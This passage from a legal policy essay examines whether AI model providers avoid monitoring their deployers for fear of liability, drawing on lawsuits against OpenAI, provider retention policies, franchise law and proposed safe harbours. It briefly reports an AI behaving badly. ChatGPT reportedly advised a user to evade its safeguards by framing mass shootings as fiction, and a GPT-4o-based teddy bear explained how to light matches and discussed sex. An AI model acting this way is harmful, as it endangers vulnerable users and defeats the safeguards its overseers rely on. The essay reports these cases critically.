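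A plaintiff who can't show that the provider flagged a user can still sue over the chatbot's answers, or argue that a careful company would have noticed the danger. Lack of knowledge hasn't kept OpenAI out of court in Florida. A widow whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates, according to Sutton (2026), *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. But if OpenAI wins these cases because it didn't know about the danger, other providers will see that not knowing helped.

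Other cases fall between these two because software flagged something, but it is less clear that any person saw it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They cited automated flags on his messages as evidence that OpenAI knew he was in danger. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son killed himself, and that Google never restricted the account. Lior thinks so many flags could support a duty to protect the son.

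A flag from software may not amount to knowledge. A classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, may mark far more conversations than anybody could read, including novels, news stories and jokes. A company can reasonably say that it doesn't know what is in all of them, but that argument gets harder to believe with each new flag on the same account. A plaintiff could also argue that the company was careless to build a system that flags conversations and then assign nobody to review them.

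OpenAI mostly disputed causation in its reply to the Raine family. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. As in the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI relied on the conversations themselves. These disputes give a provider some reason to keep good logs, even if they also make it wary of flags.

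### Would the same thing happen with a deployer?

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are using OpenAI's review against it much as a lawyer for the family in the health chatbot example would use the provider's file. The comparison is limited, though, because a provider can do more about a dangerous deployer than about a dangerous person. If the provider cuts off the health chatbot, the app stops giving bad dosing advice, at least until the deployer finds another model. Banning Van Rootselaar couldn't take away her guns, and it didn't keep her off ChatGPT.

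A provider that acts firmly against a deployer can therefore remove most of the danger itself, without having to predict anyone's behaviour or decide whether to call the police. That makes monitoring legally safer for the provider than it was for OpenAI. But if the danger comes from one of the deployer's own users, the provider may not know that person's name or address. It might only be able to tell the deployer, and a plaintiff would then ask whether it did so promptly.

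Not monitoring would also have hurt OpenAI in some ways in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The province complains of weak protections as well as silence, and OpenAI's protections would have been even weaker if it had never flagged the account. OpenAI would also still face the claims about ChatGPT's answers. Judge Corley called those answers a central issue in the litigation, particularly because Van Rootselaar had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The Canadian Press also cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. Better monitoring might have caught that fault, and not knowing about it is no defence to a claim that the product was defective.

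Without the review, however, the plaintiffs could not have argued that OpenAI's own staff saw the danger and the company chose not to make a phone call. That is their simplest argument, and a jury can follow it without understanding language models.

### Police referrals after the shooting

Within weeks of the shooting, OpenAI told Canadian officials that it had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. This is some evidence against the idea that companies monitor less after being blamed over something they flagged. But OpenAI was under heavy political pressure in Canada, and most of the lawsuits came later, so the change shows little about how companies respond to liability. It also concerns only what OpenAI does with the threats it finds, and a company can report more of those threats while monitoring less.

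Suppose reviewers at a company look at 1,000 alarming accounts a year, and ten of the users will go on to attack somebody. Under a strict test, the reviewers report 50 users to the police, including three of the ten. Under a looser test, they report 300, including eight of the ten. The looser test could save lives, but the police also get 292 reports about people who weren't going to attack anyone. The company also still has a file on each of the two attackers it didn't report.

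To avoid having such files, the company could report all 1,000 users or set its software to flag fewer accounts. Flagging fewer accounts would be cheaper and would probably please customers who care about privacy. Outsiders would have trouble noticing the change, and a victim's family would have trouble proving that it mattered.

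## Do model providers avoid watching their API customers?

In 2020, Javadi and colleagues suggested that providers of AI services might prefer to "play dumb". They had in mind services such as facial recognition and translation, and there wasn't much monitoring for a provider to avoid. Microsoft limited how quickly a customer could send requests to its face service, and Amazon wouldn't detect more than 100 faces in one image. Google didn't sell facial recognition as a service because of the potential for abuse. Limits like these make misuse harder without the company learning anything about its customers.

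OpenAI and Anthropic watch their API customers much more closely than providers did in 2020. If fear of liability were the strongest influence on providers, we would expect them by 2026 to keep few records, delete them quickly and leave others to read them. OpenAI and Anthropic do some of this too.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic can see

OpenAI logs almost all API traffic by default to look for abuse. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the logs may contain a customer's prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people.

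Classifiers also sort requests by risk. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that a customer whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error message and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model.

A deployer may have thousands of users, and only one of them may be dangerous. OpenAI therefore asks deployers to attach to each request a code that identifies the end user without revealing a name. If somebody uses an app for suspicious work in biology or chemistry, OpenAI can block that person and leave everyone else alone. Much like the staffing advice that McDonald's gave its franchisees, the codes are optional but risky to ignore. After suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation that doesn't use the codes, but only the affected user in one that does.

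OpenAI vets some customers in advance too. Security professionals and biology researchers can apply for Trusted Access. A company that gets the cybersecurity version for a managed workspace can't extend it to its own customers.

Anthropic stores less than OpenAI for most of its models. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as it stood in November 2026, it doesn't keep conversations by default, except for certain powerful models for which it requires 30-day retention. (In June, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* stated that it generally deleted API conversations within 30 days.) Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these powerful models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which any commercial customer can use. Anthropic says it keeps these records because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Automated systems review the stored conversations,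 and Anthropic may keep flagged ones for up to two years. In June, it was also keeping their safety scores for up to seven years.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also require a customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who it is and how it uses the models. This is weaker than a franchisor's right to inspect a restaurant's kitchen, since a dishonest customer can lie. But Anthropic can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules, and the terms protect Anthropic from claims by the customer over the resulting losses. Acting on a suspicion therefore carries little risk of liability to the customer.

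A provider usually sees less when it sells through another company's cloud. Under its 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic received figures such as the volume of use but not the content. AWS's *Data retention* describes a zero-retention mode in which Amazon's cloud division neither stores requests durably nor shares them with the model's provider. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, however, AWS customers had to accept data sharing with the provider before they could use it. By November, Anthropic said that data retained on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform stayed within the cloud company's environment. On Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic processes the data itself.

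This monitoring could still miss the health chatbot's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe systems for catching people who are trying to do serious harm, such as attacking a network or making a weapon. If the chatbot tells a worried father the wrong dose of painkiller, its answer looks like ordinary medical advice. A provider may not even have a rule against such advice. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found that only eight explicitly prohibited some kind of medical advice. The developers also rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, so outsiders had little way of knowing which rules had any enforcement behind them.

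### What zero data retention removes

Under a zero data retention contract, the provider processes a customer's prompts and outputs without storing them afterwards. OpenAI has to approve customers for these contracts, and Anthropic arranges them through its sales team.

A provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can no longer review past requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in another. Either question might come from an honest security worker, but together they look like preparation for an attack. The health chatbot's bad doses pose the same problem.

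Some checks apply even to customers with zero retention. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspicious ones for a person to review, whatever the customer's contract, because US law requires it to report such material. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read the conversations that its classifiers flag. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a customer who is misusing the models time to switch providers. Anthropic makes a broader exception and may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even if the customer has zero retention.

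OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to recover some of the monitoring they lose under zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) announced a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps its own conversations, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across the conversations and sends OpenAI a short signal with the type and severity of any problem. The customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI's staff can't read the conversations even after a flag. Anthropic plans a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

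The new system tells OpenAI more about customers with zero retention, because OpenAI previously checked only their individual interactions. It still limits what OpenAI learns, much as a lawyer who wanted a provider to know as little as possible might design it. If a deployer's user got hurt, the deployer would have the detailed records, and OpenAI would have only a category and a severity level. This may protect OpenAI less than it seems to. The appeals court in the *Salesforce* case refused to let a company escape liability by looking only at high-level data, and a plaintiff could argue that a series of severe alerts should have been enough to make OpenAI act.

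The design works better with a careless deployer than a dishonest one. The owner of the health chatbot might fix its instructions after seeing the alerts, but a fraudster would learn from them what to avoid.

### What deployers must do, and who pays

A provider relies more on its customers when it can see less of what they do. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for making sure their users follow its policies and for any moderation or reporting that the law requires. More generally, OpenAI's 2025 services agreement makes a customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what its app's users do.

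OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests how a deployer might do this. It recommends that deployers try to break their own apps before other people do, normally make users log in, and give users a way to report problems to a person. It also recommends having a person review outputs before use wherever possible, especially when the stakes are high. OpenAI provides a free tool for detecting unsafe content as well. The health chatbot's owner could have ignored most of this advice, which is a little like the optional robbery-prevention kit that 7-Eleven's parent company gave its franchisees.

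The contracts also move some of the cost of lawsuits to the deployer. Anthropic's customers must cover the company against third-party claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its usage policy. Anthropic covers customers against claims that their authorised use of its models infringes intellectual property. Apart from these promises, the terms cap each side's liability to the other at a year's fees.

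Suppose the health chatbot ran on one of Anthropic's models. The father's question was an input, so Anthropic could argue that the deployer had to pay the family's claim even if the deployer had broken no rule. Anthropic would lose this protection to the extent that the claim arose from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement, but ordinary carelessness isn't on that list. A provider with such a contract might therefore be able to pass on the cost of even a sloppy review, which should make it less afraid of reviewing. But the deployer's promise to pay is worth nothing if the deployer is bankrupt.

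OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which a new agreement replaced at the start of 2026, went further and made customers cover any outsider's claim related to their applications. Under its *Service Terms*, OpenAI indemnifies API customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. This gives deployers a financial reason to leave those features on. The indemnity doesn't apply to other kinds of claims, such as one over an injured child.

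### The teddy bear

The best-known case of a provider acting against a deployer began with tests by an outside consumer group, PIRG. In 2025, PIRG tested four children's toys, including Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy made using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear explained how to find and light matches. It also discussed sex at length, and AFP quotes PIRG's testers as surprised by how quickly it escalated a sexual topic that they had raised.

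OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November after PIRG reported the problem, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules against endangering or sexualising minors apply to every developer using its API, and that "we monitor and enforce them" (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*).

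OpenAI's monitoring had either missed the bear or hadn't led to a suspension. This isn't good evidence that OpenAI was choosing not to know, because a system can miss things that its owner wants to find. PIRG could also see that the product was a teddy bear. A provider sees text, and a child's question about matches may look much like an adult's. But OpenAI could have asked a customer called FoloToy what it made and who would use it. It had a reason to ask, because the older terms required a parent's consent before a customer let minors use the service.

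Acting against one deployer can also lead people to expect a provider to police the others. Futurism's *Not Playing Around* observed that the suspension could put more pressure on OpenAI to police its business customers strictly, especially since it was starting a partnership with the toymaker Mattel. A cautious lawyer might worry about that pressure, but would hardly have advised OpenAI to keep supplying the bear once PIRG's findings were public.

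The suspension didn't keep the bear off the market for long. FoloToy told PIRG that it had temporarily stopped selling all its products and was auditing their safety. AFP then found Kumma on sale again, running on a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The bear may have been safer by then, but OpenAI no longer had any control over it.

A deployer that loses access to a model may only have to connect its product to a different one, whereas a franchisee that loses its licence loses the right to use the brand. So a provider can often do more good by getting a deployer to fix its product than by cutting it off. But of the provider's possible responses, helping with the fix comes closest to controlling the deployer's business.

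### Fear of liability or fear of losing customers?

The clearest evidence about why providers limit their monitoring comes from a 2026 dispute over data retention. In June, Anthropic introduced a 30-day data retention rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a risk report quoted by Channel Insider, the company admitted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

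Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention rule. In August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the issue a big unforced error by Anthropic because its rivals had kept zero retention. Less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic announced a way to avoid it.

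The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the retreat. In November, the default for these models was still 30 days. Anthropic was offering eligible customers zero retention only for a limited time, and mainly for their own internal applications. It had also agreed to let some products built on its models offer zero retention to their own business customers, but a deployer with an app for the public wouldn't normally qualify. Anthropic therefore relaxed the requirement mainly for customers whose own staff used the model, and much less for deployers serving the public.

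This episode shows that the fear of losing business can change a provider's monitoring within months. Providers have this fear because their customers need confidentiality. OpenAI's business customers handle financial records, health data and unreleased research, and some have promised their own clients not to let anyone else keep such material. Banks and hospitals would need confidentiality even if no provider had ever faced a lawsuit.

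Data-protection law gives providers another reason not to monitor their customers. Javadi and colleagues argued that a provider that monitors for its own purposes is probably a "controller" under European law, with full responsibility for the personal data it reads. It would often need explicit consent to process sensitive data, such as health information, but couldn't tell whose consent to ask for without reading the data first. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* instead describes the business customer as the controller and Anthropic as a processor working on the customer's behalf. That description may not fit monitoring to enforce Anthropic's own rules.

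OpenAI's customers generally need its approval for a special retention arrangement before they can store data outside the United States, and these arrangements usually keep their content out of the abuse logs. This suggests that legal demands about where data goes can reduce monitoring. But American companies also want zero retention, so European law can't fully explain the demand for it.

The cost of monitoring probably matters less than it used to, because software can do the initial review. Staff still have to decide what to do about each serious flag, and perhaps argue with a paying customer about it.

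Providers also have reasons to watch their customers that are unrelated to lawsuits, and some are selfish. Anthropic forbids customers to use its service to train competing models, and it can enforce this only if it notices who is trying. Javadi and colleagues pointed out that an attempt to extract a model's secrets may involve several coordinated accounts, so the provider has to compare traffic across customers. Such a search could turn up other kinds of misuse, although it wouldn't involve checking medical advice.

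Regulation adds some pressure, but the amount varies by country. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose their acceptable use policies to the firms that build on their models, but not to enforce them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to act against users who engage in illegal activities, for example by warning or suspending them. In the United States, the law on reporting child abuse material is the reason OpenAI still keeps images that it would otherwise have promised to delete.

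None of this evidence isolates the effect of liability on how much providers monitor. A company that avoided learning what its customers do because of legal advice would be unlikely to publish that advice, and it could truthfully cite customers' privacy instead. But two facts suggest that liability isn't the main influence. Anthropic introduced its retention rule about two months after the Tumbler Ridge families sued OpenAI over an account that OpenAI had reviewed and banned. Anthropic also keeps flagged conversations much longer than the rest, even though a plaintiff would want those records most. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would probably delete the flagged conversations first, unless it expected them to help its defence.

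Liability could more easily affect what providers look for. A provider can search hard for weapons and cyberattacks, which frighten governments and threaten its own reputation, without checking the medicine doses a customer's product recommends for toddlers. Customers who accept scanning for hackers might object if a provider second-guessed their products, and medical advice is difficult to check. Fear of creating a legal duty could also contribute to this gap, but an outsider couldn't tell from the gap alone which reason was responsible.

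### How a provider's position differs from a franchisor's

The economic argument about franchising depends on a few features of the relationship. The table shows how each feature changes the pressure on a provider not to monitor its customers.

| Feature | How a model provider differs from a franchisor | Pressure not to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Shared brand | Its name is often missing from the deployer's product | Stronger |
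| Cost of observation | The traffic already passes through its own or a partner's computers | Weaker |
| Ability to pay | Its customers range from banks to start-ups with almost no assets | Stronger with poor deployers, weaker with rich ones |
| Ease of indemnity | Its standard terms can include one for every customer | Weaker, but only if the deployer can pay |
| Number of customers | It may have far too many to know individually | Stronger |

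The brand probably matters most, because it gives a restaurant chain a commercial reason to monitor, and many model providers lack that reason. The teddy bear did embarrass OpenAI, but parents usually can't tell which model is inside a toy, and most bad apps don't make the news.

Making monitoring cheaper removes only part of a provider's reason to avoid it. In the four-rule example, a firm whose liability followed control needed more than $15,000 a year in other benefits before it would monitor, of which $10,000 was expected damages and $5,000 was the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost $500 a year instead, the firm would still need more than $10,500. Lower costs may help more in a negligence case, because a provider that could have checked a deployer's traffic for a few dollars will find it harder to convince a jury that a careful company wouldn't have done so.

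A deployer's wealth matters for the same reason as a franchisee's. The two firms in the example gained from monitoring when wealth exceeded $500,000. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions has far more than that, and its indemnity is worth something. Opening a restaurant takes a fair amount of money, but a start-up can launch an app with very little. Anthropic can make such a customer pay for usage in advance, which protects Anthropic's fees but doesn't help anyone the app injures.

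A provider also can't follow up with its customers the way a franchisor can. The Domino's representative in *Patterson* looked after 101 stores. A provider with 100,000 deployers would need about 990 people to give them the same attention. Software can scan all of their traffic, but people still have to follow up on what it flags. A provider that can't keep up has a legal reason to flag fewer deployers.

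## Would legal protection for firms that monitor work?

Lawmakers could remove the disincentive to monitor by shielding firms that do so from some of the legal consequences. Section 230 and the lender exemption do this, but they equally protect a host or bank that never monitors. Other designs protect a firm only if it prevents harm, passes an audit or reports what it finds.

### Deciding that some oversight isn't control

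The simplest legal protection lists kinds of oversight that a court can't count as control. The *American Franchise Act* (H.R. 5267), a 2025 U.S. House bill, would do this for franchisors under federal union and wage law. A franchisor could be a joint employer only if it exercised "substantial direct and immediate control" over matters such as the pay, hours, hiring or discipline of a franchisee's workers. Occasional control wouldn't count.

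The bill then lists things a franchisor may safely do. The franchisor may set minimum staffing levels, supply training materials, and set minimum hiring standards to protect safety or the brand. It may also report a worker's misconduct to the franchisee, provided the franchisee decides what to do about it. Such reports counted against the company in *Browning-Ferris*.

Under the bill, a franchisor would count as controlling wages only if it actually set them. So although the bill doesn't mention payroll audits, a franchisor could probably check whether a franchisee was paying overtime without becoming a joint employer. That would be useful, because checking pay is one of the tasks franchisors had the most legal reason to avoid.

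A House committee approved an amended version of the bill by 18 votes to 15 in July 2026, according to Asian Hospitality's *AFA heads to House floor*. Henderson's *American Franchise Act Passes House* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill on 2 December by 231 to 187, with 20 Democrats in favour. The Senate companion bill, S. 3525 (*American Franchise Act*, 2025), had a committee hearing in March 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3525*. But Senate leaders hadn't committed to a vote by early December. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

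There is some testimony that the bill addresses a real problem. In *Brand Standards Are Not Employment Decisions*, Seid describes field consultants who see a franchisee struggling with staffing and are told to "say less, document more". Seid advises franchisors, supports the bill and gives no figures, but franchise owners described the same withdrawal from employment matters to the IFA. The bill might do less to reverse this withdrawal than he hopes. The National Labor Relations Board already applies a narrow test, so on union matters the bill would mainly stop a future Board from widening it. The bill would change wage law more, since wage law currently has no such rule.

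Unions object that the bill would let franchisors keep their power over workers without the responsibility. In a March letter to the House, the AFL-CIO (2026) and other unions imagine a franchisor that requires a restaurant to stay open late and use software that limits how the owner can schedule staff. If the workers wanted to bargain over their hours, the owner would have to negotiate about rules that only the franchisor can change. The unions also worry that a franchisor could give its "opinions" of particular employees to get union organisers fired. The Center for American Progress's *The American Franchise Act Would Harm Workers and Small Businesses* predicts that only "the clumsiest corporate bad actors" would still face liability.

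The objection is strongest where the franchisor causes the violation. If a payroll system that the franchisor requires fails to record overtime, as the workers in *Salazar* alleged, the franchisee alone could owe the missing wages under the bill. Shielding the franchisor from that claim has nothing to do with encouraging it to monitor. Congress could protect a franchisor that checks payroll and reports what it finds, while leaving it liable for violations caused by systems it requires.

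The bill also requires nothing in return, so a franchisor that audits payroll every month gets the same protection as one that never does. It would not affect most injury claims. Mondaq points out that franchisors would still face state labour laws and tort claims, such as those in *Patterson* and *Martin*.

A similar list for model providers could exclude reading a deployer's traffic, reporting dangerous answers and demanding a fix from what counts as control. That might reassure some lawyers, and it would help most where a provider wants to correct a deployer's instructions. But it wouldn't protect providers from the claims that monitoring makes most dangerous for them, because those depend on what the provider knew or how carelessly it acted.

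### Defences that an employer has to earn

American harassment law requires an employer to act against harassment to gain protection from liability. In 1998, the US Supreme Court held in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* that an employer is vicariously liable when a supervisor's harassment creates a hostile working environment. But the employer can escape liability if it proves that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure or otherwise avoid the harm. The defence isn't available if the supervisor's harassment led to a dismissal, a demotion or another official action against the worker.

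The facts of *Faragher* show why this encourages monitoring. Beth Ann Faragher was a lifeguard whose supervisors harassed her at a remote beach station. Boca Raton had an anti-harassment policy, but it never gave the policy to its beach staff and made no attempt to track the supervisors' conduct. The Court held that the city hadn't taken reasonable care, so its ignorance of the harassment counted against it.

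Obermeyer, in *Resolving the Catch 22*, proposed a similar defence for franchisors in 2007. Congress or the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law would first make franchisors vicariously liable for harassment and discrimination at their franchisees' outlets. A franchisor could then avoid that liability by meeting five conditions:

- It writes a non-discrimination policy for the whole chain.
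- It trains franchisees and their supervising employees.
- It runs a call centre for workers who don't feel safe complaining to their own boss, and investigates the complaints.
- It puts up notices in every outlet about the policy and the call centre.
- It requires franchisees to carry insurance for these claims, and periodically asks for proof.

Obermeyer's rule would reverse the incentive in *Patterson*, where having no procedure for collecting complaints helped Domino's. Under the rule, Domino's would have lost the defence because it had no such procedure. The insurance condition is also sensible, because it gives a worker somebody to collect from when the franchisor has met the other conditions and the franchisee cannot pay.

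Because the conditions are easy to check, they are also easy to fake. A franchisor could answer every call, investigate briefly and never find anything. Suppose, in the four-rule example, that a court accepts a $500 programme that exists only on paper in place of the $5,000 programme that halves the accidents. The franchisor then spends $500 to avoid $40,000 in liability, and there are as many accidents as before. This is worse than making the franchisor liable in every case, because it would then have paid for the real programme.

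Something like this seems to have happened with the harassment defence. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of policies and grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Most of those opinions came before the 1998 decisions, but the defence gave judges another reason to look for such policies.

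Dobbin and Kalev (2019) tested the programmes themselves in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, using data on 805 companies over 32 years. Harassment is hard to measure, so they tracked the number of women in management, reasoning that women often leave after being harassed. That number fell after companies introduced grievance procedures or training that told employees what behaviour was forbidden, and rose after they trained managers to notice trouble and step in. The measure is indirect, and companies chose when to adopt each programme. Still, the study suggests that the law rewarded some procedures that did little good or even backfired, and that teaching people to watch and intervene worked better.

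### Safe harbours for AI companies

A Texas law already protects some AI companies that discover their own violations. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bans several uses of AI, including systems that intentionally encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Only the state attorney general can sue under it, though licensing agencies can impose some follow-up sanctions. A court can't find a defendant liable if the defendant discovered its own violation through feedback from others, testing (including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) or following state agencies' guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

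Read literally, this defence protects a company that finds a violation and does nothing. Another provision gives the company an incentive to fix the violation, because the attorney general must give 60 days' notice and can't sue if the company cures it within that time and documents how. Otherwise, penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 a day if it continues. But a company that can rely on the discovery defence has less reason to fear those penalties, so a court may have to decide whether the legislature meant to excuse inaction.

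A company has a separate defence when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. A provider has this defence whether or not it monitors, so it has no reason under this law to watch for misuse by deployers. The attorney general may put mild pressure on a company by asking it to describe its monitoring after a consumer complains.

The law's protection is also narrow, because it covers only actions the state brings under that chapter. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the attorney general sued OpenAI over harmful advice from its chatbot, alleging breaches of consumer protection law. The new defences don't cover such claims. They also wouldn't stop the family in the health chatbot example from suing for negligence. The deployer in that example gave bad medical advice through carelessness, which the Texas law doesn't ban.

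*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much more valuable legal protection. A developer of the most advanced AI systems could opt into oversight by a private certifier that the government authorises and supervises. If the certifier found that it met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. The protection would cover injuries and property losses but would not affect civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that such a system might encourage, along with better security against attacks and government testing before release.

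A certified provider could then read as much traffic as it liked without worrying that people injured by misuse would use its review logs in lawsuits against it.

But those people also lose a defendant, often the only one with money. Suppose the owner of the health chatbot is bankrupt and a court decides that its instructions were misuse. The provider keeps its certificate and the child's family gets nothing, even if the provider's reviewers had seen the bad doses. A defender of the proposal could reply that better safeguards would prevent many injuries, and that families often lose these cases anyway. That reply is reasonable if certification makes developers more careful, which depends largely on the certifiers.

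Ball would let several certifiers compete, partly so that they can try different methods. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, in which developers choose the most lenient certifier. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on a similar problem, involving 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

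The result is encouraging for certification, as long as the developer doesn't pick and pay its own examiner. It may be harder to reproduce with AI, because competent reviewers may disagree about whether a provider read enough of a deployer's traffic, whereas an inspector can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again.

### Protecting what a firm finds

A narrower approach leaves liability as it is and protects the information that monitoring produces. In the 1990s, roughly half the US states passed laws that let firms keep environmental audits secret from courts or spared them penalties for violations they reported themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed secrecy, but in 1995 it adopted a policy of reducing penalties for firms that reported their own violations.

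Under the EPA's Audit Policy, revised in 2000, a firm generally has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. If the firm found the violation through a regular audit or compliance system and meets eight other conditions, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If the firm meets every condition except the one about systematic discovery, the EPA cuts that part by 75%. The EPA can still recover whatever the firm saved by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes repeat violations and ones that caused serious harm.

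Many firms used the policy, but it may not have uncovered much pollution. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that firms reported under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were mostly minor, and many were failures to file paperwork. A firm can look cooperative by reporting a late form, but the policy gives it much less reason to look for a leak that might cost millions to clean up.

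Fear of inspectors seems to matter as much as leniency. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if their state offered immunity for what they disclosed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves improved their compliance and were inspected less, compared with similar facilities that hadn't reported. But these facilities chose to report, so they may already have been planning to improve.

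Another of their studies, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), helps explain who improves. Firms were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely, and firms with poor records were less likely to. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes leniency will reform the worst firms. In Michigan, Evans, Liu and colleagues (2011) found no significant long-term effect of audits on manufacturers' compliance with hazardous waste rules in *Do environmental audits improve long-term compliance?*

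The lesson for AI is mostly that leniency has to be backed by a risk of detection. A factory that reports a leak knows an inspector might have found it anyway. Nobody routinely inspects the traffic between a deployer and a model provider, so a provider that stayed silent about bad medical advice would usually get away with it.

Full secrecy would be a poor tradeoff in the chatbot case. If the provider could withhold its review file, it would have less reason to avoid creating one. But that file may be the family's only proof that the chatbot had been giving bad doses for a month, and they need it against the deployer as well as the provider. A better rule would give the family the file but limit what they could use it to prove.

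Evidence law already offers this kind of protection to defendants who make repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure that the defendant took after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. Without the rule, a company might leave a dangerous staircase unrepaired until the trial ended. But a court may admit evidence of the repair for other purposes, including to prove control if the defendant disputes it. Illinois law allows much the same in cases like the one about the railway bridge.

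The rule would help a model provider less than it seems to. It covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. If the provider made the deployer fix half of its instructions in May and the child got hurt in June, the rule would not cover the May correction. Many courts also admit evidence of a company's investigation of an accident, even though they exclude evidence of the repair that followed. So a court might admit the provider's memo explaining why it needed a new filter, even if it excluded evidence of the filter itself.

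### A safe harbour for providers that monitor deployers

A safe harbour for model providers could combine parts of these designs. To qualify, a provider would have to prove that it did all of the following:

- It asked each deployer what its product does, and regularly sampled the traffic of those whose products could seriously injure people.
- It told the deployer about any serious danger within a few days, checked that the deployer had fixed it, and suspended the service if the deployer hadn't.
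- It required deployers in risky fields to carry enough insurance to pay injured people, and checked that they did.
- It passed an audit by somebody it neither chose nor paid directly.

In return, the provider would not be liable for the deployer's carelessness. Plaintiffs could see the provider's monitoring records, but they couldn't use its reviews, warnings or corrections as evidence that it controlled the deployer or had taken over the deployer's duty of care. The provider would remain liable for defects in its own model. It would also lose the protection for any danger that its staff recognised but did nothing about, because otherwise the rule would repeat the flaw in the Texas law.

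In the health chatbot example, suppose 3% of the app's conversations contain a bad dose, and the provider has somebody read fifty of them every week. After a month, the reviewer has read 200 conversations and would expect to find about six bad doses, with about a 98% chance of finding at least two. The provider tells the deployer to change its instructions, finds three days later that the chatbot still won't send anyone to a doctor, and suspends the app. If a child was hurt during those three days, the family could sue the deployer and collect from its insurer, but the safe harbour would protect the provider.

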